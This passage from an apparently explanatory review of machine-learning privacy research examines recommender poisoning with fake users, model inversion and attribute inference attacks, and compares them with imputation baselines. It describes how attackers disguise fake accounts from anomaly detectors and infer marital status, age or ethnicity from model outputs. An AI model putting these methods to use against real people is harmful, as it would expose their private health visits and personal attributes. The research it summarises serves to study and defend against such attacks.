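The evidence is still narrow. Each dataset had only one sensitive item, and the researchers chose the one with the most visitors or the most five-star ratings in its category. They didn't test less popular items, such as a clinic with three visitors, which might be harder to link to anything.

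The 2018 experiment shows in more detail how the number of fake users affects the attack. It also used Manhattan check-ins, but with 2,061 users, 18,176 places, five decoys and a hospital with 23 visitors. The last column shows how often the system's recommendations matched real visits held back from training.

| Fake users | Precision, one decoy | Recall, one decoy | Precision, five decoys | Recall, five decoys | Recommender's own precision |
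|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | – | 4.46% |
| 103 | 54.6% | 72.0% | 100% | 49.4% | 4.43% |
| 206 | 56.6% | 78.3% | 98.8% | 36.1% | 4.37% |
| 309 | 57.8% | 82.0% | 99.1% | 32.2% | 4.25% |
| 412 | 54.2% | 87.8% | 98.5% | 32.8% | 4.23% |

When one decoy was enough to flag someone, the attack found most of the hospital visitors, but nearly half of the people it flagged were not visitors. This is probably because the system also recommends decoys to people whose tastes merely resemble those of hospital visitors. Requiring all five decoys removed almost all of these false positives but missed at least half of the visitors. Quadrupling the number of fake users increased the number of visitors found when one decoy was enough, but reduced it when all five were required.

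The precision figures make the attack look slightly better than it was, because Hidano and colleagues left out runs in which it flagged nobody. With 103 fake users, that happened in four of the 20 runs.

The recommender's precision was low to begin with, and even 412 fake users reduced it by less than a quarter of a percentage point. An operator who monitored only the quality of the recommendations would probably see nothing wrong. The regression attack, by contrast, damages every prediction because it switches off useful attributes. The recommender attack does less damage because it has to move only a handful of items out of thousands. This is also why, according to Hidano and colleagues, fake users equal to 5% of real ones were enough, while an earlier poisoning attack designed to ruin recommendations in general needed 10% or more.

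### Would an operator catch the fake users?

The attacks with the best results in the 2020 paper use no disguise, with $\mu$ set to zero. The researchers tested these attacks against an anomaly detector, which caught every fake user. The detector learns what real users' ratings look like and flags accounts that don't fit.

They then raised $\mu$ to make the fake users look more ordinary.

| | Foursquare, no disguise | Foursquare, $\mu = 10$ | MovieLens, no disguise | MovieLens, $\mu = 0.1$ |
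|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake users caught | 100% | 42.5% | 100% | 71.6% |
| Precision | 100% | 70.8% | 74.6% | 42.5% |
| Recall | 50% | 23.3% | 23.5% | 15% |

Hidano and colleagues overstate the attack when they conclude that it can expose private behaviour while avoiding detection. Even with the disguise, the detector caught about 37 of the 86 fake users on Foursquare and 29 of the 41 on MovieLens. If an operator deleted those accounts before retraining, the attacker would have 49 left on Foursquare and 12 on MovieLens. The researchers don't report how well the attack works with those that remain, but they did find that it gets weaker with fewer fake users. An operator who noticed dozens of strange accounts all rating the same hospital and bus line might also look for others.

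The detector was set to treat at most 0.3% of the real users in its training data as anomalies, which is about five people on Foursquare. So it caught many of the fakes while flagging few real users. But it was trained on ratings that contained no fake users, which a real operator might not have. If earlier fakes had got into the data, the detector might have learned to treat them as normal.

### How much does the attacker need to know?

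The attack works best when the attacker has the exact item profile. Not every service publishes it, so Hidano and colleagues also tested an attacker who estimates it from the ratings of users with public profiles, like those on Amazon and Google Maps. Both precision and recall improved as they raised the share of users with visible ratings from none to 80%.

The attack still had moderate success when the attacker couldn't see anyone's ratings. The program that chooses the fake ratings began by giving the sensitive item and the decoys the highest possible score, which alone created some of the link between them. An attacker with no technical skill could do much the same by opening many accounts that all like the same hospital and bus line.

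The attacker also has to see what the system recommends to the target, and this is the least convincing assumption. Recommendations normally appear only on that person's screen or in their email. Hidano and colleagues concede that recommendations are harder to get than the item profile, but point out that people share them on social media and that many websites encourage this. An attacker could also look at which items people review publicly, since people are more likely to review what the system has shown them.

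But the best results require much more than an occasional shared recommendation. The attacker had to see all three decoys in a list of five on Foursquare, and all five decoys in a list of ten on MovieLens. Someone who posts about a restaurant the app suggested has shared only one item from the list. Accusing someone after seeing a single decoy is closer to the loose rule in the 2018 experiment, under which nearly half the accusations were false. A public review is even weaker evidence, because people also take buses without a recommendation.

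Retraining is a safer assumption for recommender systems, many of which update nightly or weekly. *Manipulating Machine Learning* notes that regular retraining on new data makes poisoning easier. Retraining is a poor assumption for something like a published warfarin formula, which doesn't change when someone submits new records.

Fake accounts are easy to create in small numbers. The experiments needed 86 to find about nine hospital visitors in a system with fewer than 2,000 users. At the same 5% rate, a service with ten million users would require 500,000 fake accounts. The real number may be lower, because the fake accounts mainly have to outweigh genuine ratings of the hospital and the decoys. However, neither experiment used a system near that size.

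Poisoning a recommender lets an attacker target many people without a separate set of facts about each one, which the earlier attacks required. Once the recommender is poisoned, every user who shares enough of their recommendations is exposed, including people the attacker had never heard of. The attack can also reveal past events, such as a hospital visit from years before. Hidano and colleagues compare it with an earlier attack that follows changes in public lists of similar items. That attack needs some of the target's past purchases and can reveal only what the person buys after the attacker starts watching.

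### Poisoning combined with other privacy attacks

Later researchers have also used poisoning to strengthen other attacks. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) cites work that used it to improve membership inference, and *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) mentions several studies that combined it with property inference. In one version, the attacker learns whether a group of people appears in the data at all, rather than how large its share is.

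The closest work to model inversion is *Truth Serum* (2022), which applied poisoning to attribute inference. Its attacker knows a person's whole training record except one yes-or-no attribute, such as whether they are married. The attacker adds fake copies of the record to the training data, half with "married" and half with "not married", and gives them all the same wrong label. The genuine record then trains the model towards the right label, while the fakes train it towards the wrong one. This should make the model's response to the two versions depend more on which one is genuine.

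Here, poisoning does not reduce what the attacker has to know. The attacker needs the person's non-sensitive attributes to make the fake copies, and uses those copies to extract more information from the model.

*Truth Serum* also compared the attack with imputation, which predicts the missing attribute from the known ones by ordinary statistics, without using the model. The target attribute was gender in the Adult census dataset. Without poisoning, the attack did worse than imputation. Adding the fake records made the attack more successful.

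## Can an attacker recover ordinary facts such as age or marital status?

An attacker can recover some ordinary facts without poisoning the model, but success varies widely between groups of people. Most of the evidence comes from Mehnaz and colleagues, whose targets included marital status, age group and alcohol consumption. They designed two attacks that don't use priors, unlike the 2015 rule, which tends to predict the most common value for almost everyone.

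### Comparing predictions with the known outcome

In the confidence-based attack, the attacker knows a person's real outcome and every attribute except the target. The attacker enters each possible value of the target attribute and compares the model's prediction with the real outcome. The model learned from the person's real record, so the real value should be the likeliest to produce a correct prediction, and a confident one. The attacker's choice depends on how many values produce a correct prediction:

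- If only one value does, the attacker chooses it.
- If several do, the attacker chooses the one with the highest confidence score.
- If none does, the attacker chooses the one with the lowest confidence score, because the model is least sure of its mistake there.

Suppose the curious colleague at the hospital wants to know which patients are married. Patient 11, another made-up patient, was readmitted, but the model failed to predict it.

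| Patient | Real outcome | Prediction with "married" | Prediction with "not married" | Colleague's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | readmitted | not readmitted, 0.55 | readmitted, 0.73 | not married |
| 7 | not readmitted | not readmitted, 0.88 | not readmitted, 0.81 | married |
| 11 | readmitted | not readmitted, 0.90 | not readmitted, 0.70 | not married |

Patient 6 could be called a single match, since only one value gives the right prediction. In Wu and colleagues' simplified setting, a single match made the attacker certain of the value. Real models make mistakes, so here a single match is only good evidence.

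### Doing without confidence scores

Single matches don't require confidence scores, and Mehnaz and colleagues built their label-only attack on them:

1. The attacker runs the same queries for everyone in the training data and keeps only the single matches.
2. The attacker trains a new model, the attack model, on these records. It learns to predict the matching value from the person's other attributes and real outcome.
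3. The attacker uses the attack model to guess the target attribute for everyone else.

Some of the matching values are wrong, and the attacker can't tell which. With a decision tree trained on census data, when only one value matched, it was the person's real marital status 78% of the time. With a tree trained on the General Social Survey, a single match was the person's real answer about X-rated films only 65% of the time.

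The label-only attack needs less information from the model but more about people. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* points out that the confidence-based attacker needs the non-sensitive attributes of one person, while the label-only attacker needs them for everyone in the training set. Few outsiders have all of a private dataset except the sensitive attribute.

Some services return more than a confidence score, such as an explanation of which attributes led to the prediction. *SoK*, the 2026 survey of attacks on explainable AI, describes experiments in which Duddu and Boutet inferred people's race or sex from explanations. Across four datasets, explanations alone revealed more than predictions did. They could reveal the attribute even when it was in neither the training data nor the model's input, because other attributes acted as proxies.

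### Why 80.2% accuracy can mean no attack at all

Besides the Matthews correlation coefficient, Mehnaz and colleagues use a measure called the G-mean, which also penalises an attacker who always gives the same answer. Write TP for the number of correct "yes" guesses, TN for correct "no" guesses, FP for wrong "yes" guesses and FN for wrong "no" guesses. The G-mean is

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\cdot\frac{TN}{TN+FP}}$$

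The first fraction is recall. The second, called specificity, is the share of people without the condition whom the attacker correctly leaves alone. The formula for the Matthews coefficient is

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The crude rule that labelled every readmitted patient diabetic made two correct "yes" guesses, six correct "no" guesses and two wrong "yes" guesses, and it missed no diabetic patients. Its G-mean is √(1 × 0.75), or about 87%, and its Matthews coefficient is 12/√384, or about 0.61.

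An attacker who ignores the model and says "yes" at random for a share $p$ of people has, on average, a recall of $p$ and a specificity of $1-p$. The G-mean is then $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which can't exceed 50%, and the Matthews coefficient is 0 for any $p$. An attacker who always says "no" scores 0 on both measures, no matter how accurate that answer is.

The film question shows how much this matters. These are the results against the decision tree:

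| Guesser | Accuracy | Recall | G-mean | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 80.2% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 2015 rule | 77.7% | 4.3% | 20.4% | 0.003 |
| Confidence-based attack | 61.3% | 49.4% | 56.3% | 0.111 |
| Label-only attack | 48.2% | 59.1% | 51.9% | 0.037 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The confidence-based attacker found about half of the 3,017 viewers, despite being much less accurate than someone who always says "no". But even that attack was wrong about three out of four people it identified as viewers. Against a neural network trained on the same survey, both new attacks had a G-mean of about 51.5%, barely better than a coin flip.

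### Marital status and income

The attacks did much better on marital status. Researchers use the Adult dataset, taken from the 1994 US census, to train models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Mehnaz and colleagues trained theirs on data from 35,222 people, whom they sorted into "married" (48%) and "single", which included anyone divorced, separated or widowed. They first deleted the "relationship" column, because entries such as "husband" and "wife" would have revealed marital status.

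| Guesser | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | G-mean | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "single" | 52.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 2015 rule | 61.3% | 88.1% | 22.4% | 46.7% | 0.30 |
| Confidence-based attack | 70.3% | 86.0% | 45.4% | 65.0% | 0.44 |
| Label-only attack | 70.1% | 86.4% | 44.8% | 64.7% | 0.44 |

These figures are for a decision tree, and the figures for a neural network are almost the same. Confidence scores made almost no difference. Both attacks were right about most of the people they labeled as married, but they missed more than half of the married people.

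This happened because the label-only attacker was, in effect, calling high earners married and everyone else single. The attacker found 7,548 of the 7,565 married people who earned more than $50,000, but only 26 of the 9,328 who earned $50,000 or less.

Against the neural network, the label-only attack guessed that every high earner was married and everyone else was single. Its attack model gave income 100% of the weight, and its 7,565 correct and 1,208 wrong "married" guesses match the numbers of married and single high earners. Its Matthews coefficient, which for yes-or-no answers equals the ordinary correlation between guess and truth, also matches the correlation between marital status and income. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* puts that correlation at 0.44 in this training data, ignoring the sign.

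The attack doesn't depend much on the model predicting correctly from people's real records. The confidence-based attacker was most accurate, at 89%, for the 2,871 people whose income the tree got wrong whichever marital status the attacker entered. Most were high earners whom the tree classified as low earners, and the attacker guessed that nearly all of them were married. The tree was also better at predicting low incomes than high ones, yet the attack found almost no married people among low earners.

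The attacker also had to know whether each person earned more than $50,000 to infer their marital status. Many people would sooner tell a stranger that they are married than what they earn, so it would be unusual for an attacker to know someone's income but not their marital status. The attacks worked about equally well on people outside the training data, which raises the separate question of how much the model helps at all.

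### Age group and the steak survey

In the steak survey, the model predicts how people like their steak cooked, which an acquaintance could more plausibly know. Mehnaz and colleagues tried to infer which of four age groups each of 331 respondents belonged to. The 2015 rule put everyone in the most common group, 30–44, and was right 28.1% of the time. The confidence-based attack was right 47.1% of the time and the label-only attack 40.2%.

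Single matches account for much of that success. There were 75 of them, and the label-only attack was 96% accurate on these. The accuracy on the remaining 256 people follows from the published counts:

| Guesser | All 331 people | 75 single matches | Other 256 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 rule | 28.1% | 30.7% | 27.3% |
| Confidence-based attack | 47.1% | 96.0% | 32.8% |
| Label-only attack | 40.2% | 96.0% | 23.8% |

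For people outside the single matches, the label-only attacker would have done slightly better by always guessing "30–44". Confidence scores helped a little with these people, which accounts for the whole gap between the two attacks.

The attack is more dangerous than the 40% average suggests, because the attacker can see which records are single matches and so knows which guesses to trust. An attacker who kept only those 75 guesses would have the right age group for 72 people.

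This probably depends on the tree having nearly memorised its training data. It correctly predicted the steak preferences of 96% of the people it was trained on, and the dataset was too small for the researchers to set some aside for testing. A neural network trained on the same survey got only 34% right, and Mehnaz and colleagues left it out of their attacks.

Alcohol consumption was harder to infer. About 80% of respondents drank, and the 2015 rule classified all respondents as drinkers. The label-only attack had a Matthews coefficient of 0.15 and the confidence-based attack 0.10. Mehnaz and colleagues also tried to infer both age group and drinking, attacking each with the other left blank. Accuracy for age group fell only slightly, to 44.7% for the confidence-based attack and 38.1% for the label-only attack. For drinking, the label-only attack's coefficient fell to 0.01.

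### Hiding the other attributes

All these attackers knew everything about a person except the target, but Mehnaz and colleagues also tested what happens when the attacker knows less.

A confidence-based attacker who doesn't know some of a person's other attributes can try every possible value for them. For each candidate marital status, the attacker counts how many combinations of these values lead the model to predict the right income, then picks the status with the higher count, using confidence scores to break ties. The attack worked almost as well as before, even when the attacker knew neither the person's occupation nor their capital gains. But the number of queries for the whole dataset rose from 70,444 to more than 118 million, and the researchers didn't test more than two missing attributes.

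The label-only attacker needs no extra queries when some attributes are unknown. The attack model is a collection of decision trees, and a tree that reaches a split on an unknown attribute stops and returns the most likely answer at that point. Mehnaz and colleagues hid up to nine attributes, including sex, race, occupation, education and working hours, and the results barely changed. Income alone had 90.4% of the weight in the attack model built against the target decision tree.

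An attacker still needs key information. Income was never among the hidden attributes, and without it the attack would lose nearly all of its evidence. The other attributes hardly mattered, whereas Hidano and colleagues had to poison a model to make them irrelevant. The attacker also needed full records of other people to build the attack model.

### Why women were easier to guess than men

The label-only attack against the neural network got marital status right for 85.9% of women but only 62.4% of men. Among racial groups, it was most accurate for Black people, at 78.2%. Mehnaz and colleagues call these differences "disparate vulnerability". The neural network also predicted income more accurately for women than for men, but differences in its accuracy didn't explain the gaps between racial groups.

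The income rule is a simpler explanation for the gap between women and men. According to *FairTest* (2015), which describes a tool for finding biases in data, 89% of the women in the Adult dataset had low incomes, compared with 70% of the men. An attacker who guesses that all low earners are single will be usually right about the nine in ten women this covers, but will also label about seven in ten men single, many of whom are married.

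At most about a quarter of the women could have been married. The attack was wrong about 14.1% of women, so married low earners can't exceed that share. Married high earners can't exceed 11%. Someone who guessed "single" for every woman, without querying any model, would therefore have been right at least about three quarters of the time. Much of women's apparent greater vulnerability comes from their marital status being easier to guess.

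### An attack built on invented people

The label-only attacker needs almost the whole training set, minus one column. In 2023, *Model Inversion Attack with Least Information*, by Dibbo, Chung and Mehnaz, described an attacker who needs only the model's predicted labels and a list of the values each attribute can take.

The attacker makes up a record at random and queries the model with one copy of it for each value of the target attribute. If every copy gets a different prediction, the attacker keeps them all. Otherwise, the attacker discards them, changes some of the other attributes and tries again. After repeated failures, the attacker changes fewer attributes at a time to narrow the search. The attacker then trains an attack model on the kept records, which show how the target attribute affects the prediction.

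With this method, the attacker keeps no records if the target attribute has more values than the model has labels, because at least two values must then share a prediction. The attacker keeps few records if the attribute hardly affects the prediction.

On the Adult dataset, the attack was 70.1% accurate and used half as many queries as the earlier attacks. Its accuracy was the same against a decision tree, a neural network and a logistic regression (a simple model that turns a weighted sum into a probability), with 7,565 correct and 1,208 wrong "married" guesses each time. The attacker rediscovered the income rule without seeing any real person's record.

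The results on drinking were much less stable. Against the steak tree, the Matthews coefficient was −0.13, worse than random guessing, compared with 0.15 for the earlier label-only attack. Halving the number of queries improved it to 0.01, which suggests that chance plays a large part in a dataset of 331 people. Dibbo and colleagues conclude that their attack performs comparably to existing ones, which is fair for marital status but not for drinking.

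"Least information" also describes only how the attacker builds the attack model. To use that model on a particular woman, the attacker still needs facts about her, especially her income.

### Choosing whom to attack

In *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025), Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz used the differences between groups to choose targets. They argue that a group is vulnerable when the target attribute and the outcome are strongly correlated within it. For example, an attacker can usually infer marital status from income in an occupation where nearly all high earners are married and nearly all low earners are single, but income doesn't help if marriage is equally common at both income levels.

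The attacker can't calculate this correlation without knowing who is married, but can estimate it from confidence scores:

1. Query each record once with "married" and once with "single", and keep the people whose income the model gets right both times.
2. For each group, such as an occupation, plot every person as a point, with the confidence score for "married" on one axis and for "single" on the other.
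3. Fit one line through the high earners and another through the low earners, and measure the angle between the lines.
4. Attack the groups with the largest angles until the list includes the desired share of people.

The angle works as a signal because, if a model has learned to associate marriage with high income, its confidence drops when the attacker enters "single" for a high earner or "married" for a low earner. The points for high and low earners then spread in different directions. If marital status makes little difference, the lines run close together.

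Kabir and colleagues tested the angle on 2019 census data divided into 51 groups by state. The attacker's ranking of the groups closely matched how well the attacks actually worked on them, with a rank correlation of 0.88 for the confidence-based attack and 0.91 for the label-only attack, where 1 is a perfect match. But the researchers had sampled the data so that the correlation between marriage and income rose in even steps from one state to the next. The test shows that an attacker can use the angle to detect differences between groups, but it doesn't show that real states differ this much.

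They used the Adult dataset without this adjustment, so the results give a better idea of what an attacker might achieve. One version chose groups by occupation alone. A nested version took the more vulnerable half of the data by occupation, then narrowed it by type of employer, race and sex. The table shows the label-only attack's accuracy on marital status.

| Share of people attacked | Groups chosen by occupation | Nested groups |
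|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| 50% | 73.4% | 72.2% |
| 25% | 74.9% | 73.9% |
| 10% | 81.7% | 86.8% |

Most of the improvement came only when the attacker narrowed the list to a tenth of the people. The confidence-based attack's accuracy was within about one percentage point of these figures, except on the nested 25%, where it reached 77.6%. On the adjusted census data, choosing people by state raised the label-only attack's accuracy from 61.2% for everyone to 73.8% for the most vulnerable 5%.

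The highest accuracy comes from Texas hospital records, where the target was the patient's sex. Both attacks were 100% accurate on the most vulnerable 1% of patients, compared with about 66–68% on the most vulnerable 5%. Diagnosis on admission was one of the attributes that defined the 1% group. Some diagnoses, such as complications of pregnancy, occur in only one sex, so the perfect score may be due more to the makeup of the group than to the strength of the attacks.

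The same doubt applies to the 86.8%. If 85% of the people in a group are single, guessing "single" for everyone is 85% accurate, and the reported figures include no such majority-guess baseline for the chosen groups. The targeted version of the label-only attack also needs confidence scores to choose the groups, so it is no longer label-only. Still, an attacker who can tell which guesses are likely to be right is more dangerous than the average accuracy suggests, as with the single matches in the steak survey.

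### Records with many attributes

Mehnaz and colleagues deliberately chose to attack small datasets, with only 11 to 15 attributes each. They write that attribute inference is not a realistic threat when a dataset has many attributes, because the prediction is then likely to depend very little on any one of them. A hospital model with hundreds of inputs would probably give nearly the same prediction whether the attacker entered "married" or "single".

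The number of attributes can't fully explain the results, and its effect wasn't tested. Marital status had 9.6% of the weight in the decision tree trained on the Adult dataset, and film viewing had 7.3% in the General Social Survey tree, yet the attacks were far more successful on marital status. A model with hundreds of inputs can also rely heavily on a few of them, and an attacker could still recover those.

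## Does the model reveal more than ordinary statistics would?

A model often reveals little more than ordinary statistics would, at least to a black-box attacker who already has good data about similar people. Older people are more likely to be widowed, and high earners are more likely to be married. Someone who knows a person's age, sex and job can therefore make a decent guess at their marital status without querying the model. If an attacker who does query it guesses no better, they have gained nothing from the model.

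In the census data that Mehnaz and colleagues used for training, about 86% of high earners were married, compared with 35% of low earners. Anyone who knew those two percentages could have guessed "married" for high earners and "single" for everyone else without querying any model. The label-only attack on the neural network made exactly those guesses. Mehnaz and colleagues compared their attacks with the 2015 rule and with two baselines that don't query the model. One baseline guesses the most common value and the other guesses at random, so both use none of what the attacker knows about the person.

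### Measuring what the model adds

A better baseline is imputation, which predicts the missing attribute from the known ones without using the target model. Survey researchers have studied it since the 1970s as a way to fill gaps in their data. If $x_K$ stands for the attributes the guesser knows, the imputed value is

$$\hat{x}_t = \arg\max_v \Pr[x_t = v \mid x_K]$$

The model's contribution is the attacker's success rate with the model minus the success rate of imputation without it. For a fair comparison, the attack and the imputation must use the same facts about the person and the same data about the population. If the attacker knows that a patient was readmitted to hospital, the imputation should use that fact too.

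Suppose the curious colleague tries to work out which patients at a much larger hospital are married, with these invented results:

| Guesser | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Always "married" | 60% |
| Imputation | 75% |
| Attack on patients in the training data | 78% |
| Same attack on patients outside the training data | 77% |

The attack beats the majority guess by 18 percentage points, but imputation alone gains 15 of those points, so the model adds only 3. The attack's advantage score falls from 0.45 to 0.12 when the baseline is imputation instead of the majority guess.

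If imputation works equally well on both groups of patients, those 3 points have two sources:

$$78 - 75 = (77 - 75) + (78 - 77)$$

Two points of the attacker's advantage come from general patterns that the model captured better than the imputer did, so the attacker gains them against any patient. The remaining point comes from having the patient's own record in the training data. Researchers disagree about whether the first two points count as a privacy leak.

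### Inside and outside the training data

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines an attack's "attribute advantage" as its success rate on people in the training data minus its success rate on people from the general population. This excludes whatever the attack can infer equally well about people in the general population.

The researchers considered subtracting the success rate of the best possible imputation instead, but decided against it because a model that has learned a general trend would score highly even if it revealed nothing specific about its training records. They attribute inferences drawn from such a trend to patterns that already exist in the population.

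An attacker can raise the score on Yeom and colleagues' measure by deliberately guessing badly for people who seem to be outside the training data. The researchers accept this loophole because an attacker who can tell who was in the training data has already breached privacy through membership inference.

They work out a simple case exactly. Suppose a gene has two equally common variants, and switching from one to the other changes a model's predicted warfarin dose by $\tau$. The model's errors follow a bell curve, with standard deviation $\sigma_S$ for training patients and $\sigma_D$ for everyone else. The attacker chooses the variant whose predicted dose is closer to the real one. The attribute advantage is

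$$\text{Adv} = \Phi\left(\frac{\tau}{2\sigma_S}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{\tau}{2\sigma_D}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a bell-curve value is less than $z$ standard deviations above its average. If the standard deviation is 1 mg for training patients and 2 mg for others, the results are:

| Effect of the gene on the predicted dose | Success on training patients | Success on other patients | Attribute advantage |
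|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 mg | 54.0% | 52.0% | 0.02 |
| 2 mg | 84.1% | 69.1% | 0.15 |
| 10 mg | over 99.9% | 99.4% | 0.006 |

The advantage is largest for the medium-sized effect. With the 10 mg effect, the attacker guesses almost everyone's gene correctly, but the advantage is close to zero because the attack also works on people outside the training data. So a low advantage doesn't mean the attack is weak.

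On real warfarin data from 4,819 patients, the advantage grew as the model overfitted, that is, as its errors on new patients grew relative to its errors on training patients. On Netflix film ratings, none of the attacks could effectively infer whether a user had watched a particular film.

Mehnaz and colleagues kept 10,000 people from the Adult dataset and 5,079 from the General Social Survey out of the training data. Their attacks worked about as well on these people as on those in the training data, so the attribute advantage, which is the difference between the two, was near zero. They treat this as a further danger because the attacks also breach what they call "distributional privacy".

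A leak about individuals is most plausible in the steak survey, where the decision tree had nearly memorised its data. But the experiment held no people back from training and had no imputation baseline, so there is no way to tell how much of the attacks' success came from memorised records.

### Revealing membership without revealing an attribute

Yeom and colleagues also used membership inference to infer a missing attribute. The attacker fills in each possible value and uses a membership attack to judge which completed record was in the training data. On the warfarin data, this worked better than inverting the model directly.

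Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, tried the same approach on classifiers. Even when attackers could tell from a model who was in its training data, they gained a negligible advantage in finding exact attributes. This was true even of heavily overfitted models.

A membership attack usually has to tell a training record from a very different record, while an attribute attack has to tell it from copies that differ only in the missing attribute. Suppose an overfitted hospital model gives patient 6's real record a confidence score of 0.99 and a typical record from outside the training data 0.70. An attacker can easily tell the records apart. But if the score is still 0.99 after the attacker changes patient 6's postcode, the attacker can't tell from the score which postcode is real.

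Zhao and colleagues use the term "strong membership inference" for the ability to tell a training record from a close neighbour. They prove that an attack can succeed at ordinary membership inference but do no better than chance at the strong version. They also prove that exact attribute inference requires the strong version if the neighbouring records are about as plausible as the real one. This condition is reasonable when the neighbour is a shopping record with one purchase removed, but not when it is a hospital record that combines "male" with complications of pregnancy.

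Their datasets also made the attacker's task hard. The shopping records had 599 yes-or-no attributes and the location records had 467, so changing one attribute barely changed the record. In a census record with a dozen attributes, each one can affect the prediction more. The failure therefore supports Mehnaz and colleagues' view that attribute inference is unrealistic on records with many attributes, but it is weaker evidence about records with few.

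In approximate attribute inference, the attacker's answer only has to be close to the truth. Zhao and colleagues found that the attacker's advantage was significantly larger here than in exact inference, and that it increased with overfitting. However, they set a low bar, counting an answer as close if it was no further from the truth than a random guess would be. Approximate answers are useful for a number such as age, or for several missing attributes at once, but not for a single yes-or-no question, such as whether someone is married, where an answer is either right or wrong.

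Like Yeom and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker already knows the general patterns in the population. They acknowledge that correlations can be a privacy problem when the attacker doesn't know them, but they don't study that case.

### Testing attacks against imputation

In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) varied how much data the attacker had. They first gave the attacker plenty of data and measured how accurately attacks inferred gender, race and ethnicity. In three of four tests, always guessing the most common value was more accurate than the confidence-based attack of Mehnaz and colleagues. The only attack that consistently beat the majority guess combined confidence scores with imputation, and it was about as accurate as imputation alone.

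An attacker can score high accuracy by always guessing the most common value, so Jayaraman and Evans then tested how well an attacker could find people with a less common one. They trained one neural network on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict surgical procedures, and another on 50,000 census records to predict who earned more than $90,000 a year. From 10,000 people in each training set, the attacker had to choose the 100 most likely to be Hispanic in the hospital data, or Asian in the census data. Random choices would give a precision of about 28% for the hospital data and 6% for the census data.

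The imputer was a separate neural network, trained on complete records of people outside the target model's training data. The black-box attacker entered "Hispanic" for each patient and used the model's confidence in that patient's real procedure as a score. The white-box attack was new:

1. The attacker takes complete records of other people and changes every non-Hispanic person's ethnicity to "Hispanic".
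2. The attacker runs all the records through the model and finds the ten neurons, or internal units, whose activity best separates the people who really are Hispanic from the altered records.
3. The attacker enters "Hispanic" for each target and uses the activity of those ten neurons as a score.

The table shows the precision of each attacker's 100 choices by the number of complete records the attacker had. The combined attacks use a decision tree to merge the two scores.

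| Attacker | Hispanic: 5,000 records | Hispanic: 500 | Hispanic: 50 | Asian: 5,000 records | Asian: 500 | Asian: 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation | 62% | 39% | 24% | 91% | 25% | 55% |
| Black-box | 28% | 28% | 28% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Black-box and imputation | 60% | 42% | 33% | 89% | 27% | 60% |
| White-box | 49% | 52% | 47% | 85% | 82% | 67% |
| White-box and imputation | 64% | 51% | 50% | 87% | 85% | 73% |

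On its own, the black-box attack did no better than random choice. Adding it to imputation didn't help an attacker with 5,000 records. It helped slightly when the attacker had fewer, but most of those gains were within the margin of error.

When the attacker had 5,000 records, the white-box attack didn't clearly beat imputation either, but it was much better when the attacker had only 500 or 50. Another version multiplied the white-box and imputation scores. With 500 hospital records, it reached a precision of 62%, the same as imputation with 5,000 records.

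The imputation baseline may have been too weak in some of these tests. On the census data, it did much worse with 500 records than with 50, which suggests that the imputer was a poor fit. Only about 30 of those 500 records would have described Asian people, very few for a neural network to learn from. A simpler statistical method might have narrowed the white-box attack's 57-point lead.

The model can also expose individuals in ways that averages don't show. Even with 5,000 records, about 76 hospital patients had very high white-box scores although the imputer gave them a low probability of being Hispanic. About 39 of them, or just over half, were Hispanic, compared with 28% of the data as a whole. An attacker who trusted those scores would still be wrong about almost half of the group.

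### A leak about individuals or about everyone?

Jayaraman and Evans removed those 39 or so patients from the training data and retrained the model. About 23 of them were still exposed, and about 11 other patients became newly exposed. Most of the exposure therefore didn't depend on the patient's own record. Roughly 15 patients were no longer exposed, but retraining alone can change a model's scores, so removing their records may not be the reason.

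The white-box attack also worked about as well on people outside the training data. In the hospital data, its precision was 49% for training patients and 48% for others. In the census data, it was 88% and 89%. These figures are weaker evidence than they look because the models were trained with differential privacy, which limits differences between the two groups.

One interpretation is that such attacks don't leak anything about individuals. Jayaraman and Evans cite the computer scientist Frank McSherry for the view that statistical inference is just science. If a hospital discovers that diabetic patients tend to come back, it has learned something about diabetes, and it would infer the same about a patient who withheld their record. Suri and Evans (2022) point out in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* that inferring statistical facts about the training data is hard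 to distinguish from the purpose of machine learning, which is to capture such facts.

The other interpretation is that the model leaks something about everyone in the population, including people who never gave the hospital any data. Jayaraman and Evans argue that the source of the inference makes no difference to a person it harms. The source does affect how people can protect themselves. Refusing to contribute a record prevents the model from memorising it, but doesn't protect that person from inferences based on general patterns. Only the model's owner can reduce that risk, by limiting access to the model or what it discloses.

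The second interpretation is more convincing when the attacker couldn't have learned the pattern elsewhere. In *Attribute Inference Attacks Pose Distribution Inference Risk to Models*, Jayaraman says that researchers often dismiss the risk because they assume population statistics are public. He argues that disclosing those statistics is a severe privacy risk when they are private.

### Could the attacker have learned the pattern elsewhere?

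Jayaraman and Evans also tested attackers whose data came from an unrepresentative part of the population. One attacker had 5,000 records from the 266 Texas hospitals with the fewest patients, where the share of Hispanic patients was much lower than in the training data. Imputation had a precision of 44%, compared with 49% for the white-box attack and 52% for the two scores multiplied. Another attacker had 500 census records from the least populated areas, and precision was 46% for imputation and 85% for the white-box attack. Access to a model can therefore make up for scarce or skewed data, at least when the attacker can see the model's internals.

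There is less evidence that black-box access can do the same. Dibbo and colleagues' attack used invented people instead of real records, and it found the link between income and marriage. But few attackers would need a model to learn that high earners are more likely to be married.

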